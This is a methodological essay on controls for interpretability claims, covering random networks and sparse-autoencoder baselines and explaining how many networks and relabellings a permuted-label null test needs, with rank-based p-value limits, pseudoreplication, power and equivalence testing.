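Heap and colleagues separated the networks better with a different score, the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens. This entropy is zero if the latent responds to a single token and higher if it responds to many. It rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, but in the random ones it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Such latents are easy to explain, which may be why random networks score so well.

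High entropy isn't sufficient evidence of abstract features, because entropy was also high throughout the networks with noise inputs. Tokens in those networks have no stable identity, so a latent's activity is spread over many of them. A researcher would need both high entropy and an explanation that predicts where the latent is active.

A score that separates trained from random networks would show only that training mattered. A language model trained on text with its words in random order might learn many of the same features as one trained on ordinary text, from word frequencies alone.

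### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three baselines by keeping the trained language model and randomising parts of the autoencoder.

- One had fixed random decoder directions, but the encoder could still learn when to use them.
- Another had a fixed random encoder, but the decoder and the activation thresholds could still learn.
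- A third could adjust its decoder directions, provided each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The main experiments used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers. Korznikov and colleagues summarise the results with these scores.

| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
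| Interpretability of the latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model through its latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that an autoencoder can score almost as well when some of its parts aren't learned freely, but not that it can score well without learning anything. The third baseline in particular has more freedom than its description suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its starting point. By comparison, two random directions in a layer of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The baseline with a fully fixed decoder is therefore a stricter test of whether the directions need to be learned.

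Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control, using artificial activations with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point combined about 20 of them. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

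When all features were equally common, the fourth type of autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the task was possible. The other types failed at it but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't establish that an autoencoder has found the right features, even when they exist.

### A random dictionary that narrowed a claim

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) applied a control of this kind to their own finding. They taught the language model Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions by training it on 900 example answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

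To measure the effect, they used autoencoders trained on the original model at two layers. They linked latents in the earlier layer to latents in the later one by how strongly the two were active together on 500 prompts, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The displacement between two models is the fraction of all links found in either model that appear in only one of them.

Fine-tuning displaced the links by 0.057 to 0.062. Two fine-tuned models that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, so the change was larger than the variation between repeat runs. Chen and colleagues still detected the change when they replaced the trained encoder with random directions, keeping the number of latents and active latents the same. They concluded that the detection doesn't depend on the learned dictionary, which is needed only to name the features involved. The results therefore support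 the claim that fine-tuning changed the geometry of the activations, but not that it changed a particular set of learned concepts.

The random-dictionary result comes from only one random dictionary, and the comparison used the variation between models trained by reinforcement learning instead of the variation between SFT runs. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues warn against using the variation from one training recipe to judge another. The two kinds of variation were similar with the trained dictionary, but they may not be with a random one.

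Comparing fine-tuned models with the original model also showed that reinforcement learning barely changed how concentrated the link weight was among the latents. In the original model, the top 1 per cent of latents already received 42.7 per cent of the weight. A study of the final model alone could have credited this concentration to reinforcement learning.

A hardware difference caused another false pattern. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four models for 12 steps with DPO, a method that trains on preferred and rejected answers. They also trained a separate set of four and measured those after 29 and 60 steps. At first, the number of models displaced beyond the variation between repeat runs rose from 0 at 12 steps to 2 at 29 and 4 at 60. But the original model's links had been produced on a different type of graphics processor from most of the others. When Chen and colleagues used the same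 type for all the links, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the trend. Researchers should score a network and its control on the same hardware when differences are this small.

### Fine-tuning on shuffled answers

The random dictionary and the repeat runs can't show whether SFT changed the links because the model learned to call functions. Chen and colleagues note that the change may be a general bias from training on a narrow set of examples. To test this, a researcher could fine-tune a control from the original model on the same 900 prompts and answers, with the answers shuffled among the prompts. The control would be trained on the same style of text, but the answers would no longer fit the requests.

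The original model then replaces the untrained control in the patterns of scores described earlier. But both fine-tuned models keep what they learned in pretraining. If the original model could already call functions, the control may be able to as well, so the test cannot show where that earlier ability came from.

Two experiments described earlier come close to this control. Li and colleagues adapted a small language model to a robot arm with shuffled geometry, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT on random sentiment labels.

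A fine-tuned control probably has enough capacity to memorise its answers, but it may not be trained for long enough. Matching 900 known answers to 900 prompts takes log₂(900!) ≈ 7,500 bits, and the adapters that Chen and colleagues trained contain about 6 million parameters. However, their SFT runs lasted only 29 steps, which is probably too short to memorise hundreds of arbitrary pairs. Training the control for longer would create the kind of mismatch described earlier.

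Researchers can avoid this mismatch by fine-tuning the control on a different task that it can learn. Jiang did something similar with small networks trained from scratch on strings of brackets. One group learned to predict the type of the most recent bracket still open, and the other learned to predict the nesting depth. Jiang probed both groups for the bracket type, using test strings in which neither bracket counts nor the last four symbols helped predict it.

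| Training target | Probe accuracy, transformer | Probe accuracy, Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket type | 96.1% | 80.4% |
| Exact depth | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| Depth in two classes | 56.0% | 54.8% |

These figures come from the third of four layers, and guessing gives 50 per cent. Mamba is a recurrent alternative to the transformer. All groups had the same inputs, so the training target must have affected what the probe could read. The two-class version of depth shows that the number of possible answers doesn't explain the difference.

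In larger pretrained models, the difference disappeared when Jiang compared the groups at the first checkpoint where each reached the same task accuracy. The comparison of targets therefore also depended on how well each model had learned its task.

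## How many models a null test needs

Majhi trained one network on random labels, and Li and colleagues trained three for each version of their robot policy. Having so few networks limits how strong the evidence against a null hypothesis can be, even when the difference in scores is very large.

### The smallest p-value that ranks allow

Suppose one real-task network scores higher than all five controls. If the null hypothesis is true and the six networks were trained independently, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the real-task network comes first with probability 1/6. With m controls, the probability is 1/(m + 1).

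With n real-task networks and m controls, there are C(n + m, n) equally likely ways for the real-task networks to occupy n of the n + m ranks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Only one of them puts every real-task network above every control, so the smallest possible p-value is

1 / C(n + m, n)

If the researcher did not predict the direction, the p-value doubles, because the opposite result would also have counted. The standard rank-sum test counts the pairs in which a control outscores a real-task network. The last column below gives the largest number of such pairs that keeps the one-sided p-value below 0.05.

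| Real-task networks | Controls | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p | Reversed pairs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 0.333 | Cannot get below 0.05 |
| 1 | 20 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 | 0.095 | 0 of 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.100 | Cannot get below 0.05 |
| 3 | 5 | 1/56 ≈ 0.018 | 0.036 | 1 of 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/252 ≈ 0.004 | 0.008 | 4 of 25 |

With three networks trained on the true labels and three controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, exactly the conventional threshold. For a fixed total number of networks, an even split allows the smallest p-value. With ten networks, the minimum is 0.004 if five are controls, but 0.1 if nine are.

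The 1/(m + 1) limit also applies to shuffles of a probe's labels. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could recover 35 word categories, such as animals, from the matrix that turns a language model's last hidden state into word scores. They shuffled the labels 20 times per category, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21 ≈ 0.048. They also counted the categories whose scores exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. With 20 shuffles, that percentile lies between the two highest shuffled scores, so about three categories would pass by chance. In the experiment, 33 of the 35 had passed by training step 512.

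A p-value at its lower limit doesn't show how far a score is above the mean of its shuffled scores. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, two probes both had a p-value of 0.0099, the smallest that 100 shuffles allow. One scored 0.836, about 4.6 standard deviations above its shuffled mean. The other scored 0.793, which was 29 standard deviations above its shuffled mean because its shuffled scores varied much less.

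These limits count the real labelling, as does the p-value formula given earlier for probes on random networks. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that formula for distinct relabellings. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), most published permutation p-values are too low by about 1/m. This error hardly matters with 1,000 shuffles, but with five controls it can give a p-value of zero when the correct value is 0.167.

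Some researchers count any score outside the range of the controls, above or below, as a difference. With m controls, this happens by chance with probability 2/(m + 1). In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) compares simulated fly nervous systems with copies whose connections he shuffled. He gives the probability of such a chance result as one in three with five copies and about one in five with ten, so he treats a single one as an indication and looks for agreement elsewhere.

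In one of Muñoz Arias's comparisons, a neuron that drives feeding fired 20.1 times per second in the female fly's network, below all five copies with connections shuffled within cell types (24 to 45). In the male fly's network it fired 51.0 times per second, within the copies' range of 50.6 to 54.4. He concludes that a neuron's exact partners within a cell type do not matter for feeding. The female fly's result alone would have contradicted that conclusion.

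The calculation changes if each control starts from the same initial weights as one real-task network, because the scores then form pairs. Under the null hypothesis, either member of a pair is equally likely to score higher, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value for n pairs is 1/2ⁿ. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) reports this limit for a test of whether models of brain recordings reveal whose brain was recorded. A probe identified the person 48 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent after the identities were shuffled. But with three seeds, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.125 one-sided or 0.25 two-sided, so Bindra calls the evidence descriptive. Pairing can remove some of the variation due to initial weights, but a one-sided p-value below 0.05 requires at least five pairs.

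### The mean plus two standard deviations

Another common criterion requires the real-task network to score more than two standard deviations above the mean of the controls. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, this happens by chance 2.3 per cent of the time. In practice, researchers estimate both from the controls. With only three controls, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate.

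The appropriate test treats the real-task network as one more draw from the same distribution:

t = (x − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/m))

Here x is the real-task score, and x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the m control scores. The 1 under the square root accounts for the new network's variation, and 1/m accounts for the error in the estimated mean. If the null hypothesis is true, t follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With three controls, a score two standard deviations above the mean gives t = 2/√(4/3) ≈ 1.73, and t would exceed that by chance 11 per cent of the time.

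| Controls | False positives with "mean plus two standard deviations" | Standard deviations needed, one-sided 5% test | Standard deviations needed, two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3% | 3.37 | 4.97 |
| 5 | 7.1% | 2.34 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 4.4% | 1.92 | 2.37 |
| 20 | 3.3% | 1.77 | 2.14 |

Clinical researchers have the same problem when they compare one patient with a few volunteers. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of a person with synaesthesia, uses this modified t-test because the usual method overstates how abnormal a person is when there are fewer than 50 controls. *Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia* (2026) uses the same kind of test for people with difficulty recognising faces.

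This test can produce much smaller p-values than a rank-based test. A score ten standard deviations above the mean of three controls has a p-value of about 0.007, compared with 0.25 using ranks. The difference comes entirely from assuming that the scores are normally distributed, which three scores are too few to check. The assumption would fail if, for instance, most controls had almost the same score but an occasional one developed circles.

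### Two seeds out of three

Some criteria allow for a failed run, such as a requirement that at least two of three real-task seeds beat all five controls. This happens when real-task networks occupy the top two of the eight ranks. The third real-task network can have any of the other six ranks, so the chance probability is

6/56 = 3/28 ≈ 0.107

If all three must beat the controls, the probability falls to 1/56, or 0.018. If one is enough, it rises to 3/8.

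The researcher compares all three seeds with the same five controls, so the results are not independent. If those controls happen to score low, every seed has a better chance of beating them. Treating the seeds as three separate tests, each with a one-in-six chance of success, therefore gives probabilities that are too low, 0.074 for at least two successes and 0.005 for three.

### What counts as one replicate

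The sample size in these calculations is the number of networks, which doesn't increase when a researcher scores more layers, attention heads or test images.

*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* distinguishes the experimental unit, the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment, from the observational unit, the smallest entity that the researcher measures. In a permuted-label control, the treatment is the set of labels, and the whole network receives it. The network is therefore the experimental unit, while its layers and heads are observational units. Treating observational units as independent experimental units is called pseudoreplication, and it increases false positives.

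The mistake is common in biology. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed experiments that treated parent animals and measured their offspring. Of these, 22 per cent replicated the correct unit, 46 per cent had pseudoreplication, and the rest gave too little information to tell. The layers of a network are like the offspring, since they all share one treatment and one training run.

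If k scores from one network have a correlation of r with one another, they contain as much information about the average as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent scores. For twelve layers with a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. Five such networks provide 60 layer scores but only about as much information as six independent ones.

*Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* also distinguishes multiple outcomes from repeated measures. Several different scores for one network are multiple outcomes, while the same score at several checkpoints is a repeated measure. Neither adds an experimental unit, and the paper recommends adding independent units rather than taking more observations of each.

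What counts as a replicate depends on the claim. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small language model with six seeds. All six networks learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, but each used different attention heads. This gives six replicates for the claim that such training produces a small group of retrieval heads, but a claim about one particular head would probably fail on another seed. Xu also compared how strongly heads in several larger models attended to the relevant position and to 500 random positions per model. Those comparisons show how unusual a head is within its network, but not whether another training run would produce a similar head.

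The word "seed" can also mislead. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, the three seeds control which genes enter the analysis and how those genes are split into training and test sets, so they are not repeat runs of the model. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), a study of image generators, uses "seed" only for the random noise from which an image starts, and "replicate" for a new training run on a newly drawn subset of the data. It reports three replicates.

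Repeating the analysis is also no substitute for repeating the training. In one study, He and colleagues trained three small language models, each with a different learning rate for the output matrix. They fitted three sparse dictionaries to each model's output matrix over the course of training. With every dictionary, the typical feature peaked at step 128 for the lowest rate, 64 for the middle rate and 32 for the highest. The order therefore doesn't depend on the dictionary fit, but it comes from only three training runs, which would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

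### One relabelling or several

A control's score can depend on both its seed and its relabelling. Let L be the variance between relabellings and S the variance between seeds on the same relabelling. With R relabellings and K seeds for each, the variance of the controls' average score is

L/R + S/(RK)

Suppose there are five controls, and the variance in scores due to relabelling (L) and the variance due to seed (S) are both 1. The variance of the mean control score is 1.2 with one relabelling and five seeds, but 0.4 with five relabellings and one seed for each. Using one relabelling also hides the variance due to relabelling, because the spread of the five scores then reflects only S. If the labelling determined the score completely, more seeds would add no information, and the real-task networks could beat one arbitrary relabelling half the time by luck.

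It is therefore usually best to give each control its own relabelling and seed, but there are exceptions. Agudelo and colleagues needed a single stored relabelling because their score compared training runs with one another. Baygorrea and Gomes's grid of three relabellings and three sets of initial weights can separate L from S, which neither of the five-network designs can do.

*ReplayLens* applied the recommended design to the part of an AI agent that records past outcomes, fitting five controls, each with its own label permutation. On two of three measures, all five controls had the opposite sign to the real fit, and on the third they varied around zero. Shuffled labels therefore don't always give an average score of zero, so assuming zero would be a poor substitute for training controls. But comparing one real fit with five controls still can't give a p-value below 1/6.

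The true labels are only one labelling, so if every labelling shifts the score slightly in its own way, all the real-task networks share the same shift. With enough seeds, a test will detect this shift even if it has nothing to do with the rule. To avoid this, the researcher can average the real-task scores and rank that average among the averages for R relabellings, using the same number of seeds for each. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/(R + 1), so getting below 0.05 takes at least 20 relabellings. The precaution matters little in a small experiment where scores vary much more between seeds than between relabellings.

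### Structure that forms in most runs

A strict criterion can easily lead researchers to reject a true claim. Suppose circles form in 80 per cent of networks trained on modular addition. The chance that five networks all have them is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so a criterion that requires circles in every network would fail in about two experiments out of three. The 80 per cent figure also depends on the threshold for counting a circle, as with Howe's stalled network.

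A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. This calculation assumes that a network with circles scores above every control and that a network without them scores like a control. With five real-task networks and five controls, complete separation occurs in about 41 per cent of experiments. This is higher than the 33 per cent chance that all five real-task networks have circles, because a network without circles sometimes scores above every control by luck. The rank-sum test, which allows up to four reversed pairs, detects the effect in about 77 per cent of experiments. Its false-positive rate is 4.8 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for complete separation, but this is still below the conventional 5 per cent limit. With three real-task networks and five controls, the rank-sum test's power is about 65 per cent.

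A small number of controls also gives only a rough estimate of how often the structure forms without the rule. If the true share of controls with circles is q, the chance of seeing none in five is (1 − q)⁵. This is still 5 per cent when q is 0.45, so nearly half of all such networks could have circles even if none of the five controls does. By the same calculation, 59 controls without circles are needed to bring the upper limit on q below 5 per cent.

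### Showing that a difference is small

Failing to beat the controls does not prove a structure claim false, because the experiment may have had too little power to detect a difference. To show that any difference is negligible, the researcher needs an equivalence bound, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The researcher should set the bound before seeing the results, for instance at a quarter of the difference between an untrained network and a positive control with a full circle.

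The researcher then calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the average scores:

difference ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here, s is the standard deviation within each group and t is the 95th percentile of the t distribution with n + m − 2 degrees of freedom. If the whole interval lies between minus the bound and plus the bound, the two kinds of network count as equivalent. The interval is 90 per cent because the method tests each end separately at 5 per cent. To reject a structure claim, only the upper end has to be below the bound, since the claim requires real-task networks to score higher.

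Suppose five real-task networks have an average Gini coefficient of 0.42 and five controls have an average of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. The difference is 0.02, and the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.08. If the bound is 0.10, the researcher can conclude that the real-task networks don't score meaningfully higher. If the bound is 0.05, the result is inconclusive, and the researcher would need about 17 networks of each kind, with the same averages and spread, to bring the upper end of the interval below 0.05.

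### Several nulls and many scores

Different nulls rule out different explanations, so a result can pass one and fail another. The study of biological models tested 141 hypotheses about the geometry of gene representations, using several kinds of shuffle on already trained models. In lung tissue, loops among the genes were stronger in 11 of 12 layers than they were after shuffling the features. But none of 24 tests was significant against a null that rewired the graph of neighbouring genes while preserving each gene's number of neighbours.

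Consistent improvements can be equally misleading if they are compared with zero rather than with the improvements that shuffled data produces. One measure of curvature improved the prediction of which genes regulate each other in all 24 of its test rows, by 0.079 on average. If the rows were independent and the measure had no effect, all 24 would improve in about one in 17 million experiments. Yet the improvement did not exceed the 95th percentile of the null distribution in any of the six combinations of tissue and data split.

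In the study's strict final audit, only 15 of 25 rows and 3 of 9 combinations beat every kind of null, mainly in immune tissue. Across the whole screen, about 27 findings passed their main null, but fewer than 15 survived the strictest comparison. Larger effects weren't more reliable. Adding biological annotations to the strongest finding raised its effect from 0.094 to 0.134 but reduced the share of combinations that beat the null from 100% to 0%.

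If a result must beat every null, no correction for the number of nulls is needed. When any one null explanation is true, the result has at most a 5 per cent chance of beating that null, and so no greater chance of beating them all. This requirement lowers power. Each kind of control also needs enough networks of its own, because the limits on p-values apply to each comparison separately.

Trying several scores and reporting any that succeed raises the chance of a false positive. With ten independent scores, each tested at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one is 40 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of scores. A comparison of five networks with five others then allows at most twelve scores, and a comparison of three with five allows at most two. With more scores, even complete separation between the two groups cannot reach the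 corrected threshold.

A less wasteful method uses the largest difference over all the scores as a single test statistic. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) records the largest difference in any feature's average activation between two groups of inputs for each of 200 label permutations. These maxima averaged 1.43, and none reached the real maximum of 31.55, which gives a p-value just below 0.005 however many features there are. The choice of units mattered, though. When the paper divided each difference by the feature's standard deviation, random labels appeared to give larger values than real ones, because noise dominated the divisor.

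To use this method on networks, the researcher reassigns the names "real-task" and "control" in every possible way and finds the largest difference across the scores each time. The smallest possible p-value remains 1/C(n + m, n), so a test of five real-task networks against five controls could still reach 0.004 when comparing twenty scores.

### A reporting rule for three to five networks

For a permuted-label control with only a few networks, the following rule keeps the claim in proportion to the evidence.

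1. Before training, choose one main structure score, its expected direction, the number of networks, the null criterion and the equivalence bound.
2. Train three to five real-task networks and at least five controls. Give every network its own seed and every control its own relabelling.
3. Report the score and training accuracy of every network, including those in which the structure did not form.
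4. Report the exact rank-based p-value next to the smallest one the design allows, and count networks rather than layers, heads or analysis runs.
5. Describe any other scores without claiming significance, unless the test corrects for them.

The conclusion then depends on the result. The p-values below are one-sided.

| Result | What the researcher can report |
|---|---|
| One real-task network above all five controls | An indication only (p = 0.167) |
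| Three real-task networks above all three controls | Complete separation, but not below the usual threshold (p = 0.050) |
| Three against five, with at most one reversed pair | The labels affect the score with this recipe (p ≤ 0.036) |
| Five against five, with at most four reversed pairs | The labels affect the score with this recipe (p ≤ 0.048) |
| More reversed pairs, with the upper end of the interval below the bound | Any advantage of the real-task networks is too small to matter |
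| More reversed pairs, with the upper end of the interval above the bound | The experiment does not settle the claim |
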